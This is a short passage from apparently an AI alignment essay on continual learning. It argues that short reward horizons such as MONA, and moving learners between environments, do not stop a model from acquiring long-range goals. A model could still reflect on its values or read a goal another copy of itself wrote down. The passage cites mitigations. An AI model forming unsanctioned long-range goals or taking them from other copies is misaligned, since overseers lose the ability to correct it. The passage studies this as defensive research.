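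Short reward horizons also don't prevent a model from acquiring long-range goals in other ways. MONA removes the reward for multi-step strategies, but it doesn't stop a model from reflecting on its values or reading a goal that another copy has written down. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between environments has the same limitation, because it only changes which consequences affect training. For these risks, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests limiting how far a model can drift, keeping its memories readable by people, and doing a small amount of training in the intended character before deploying each daily update.
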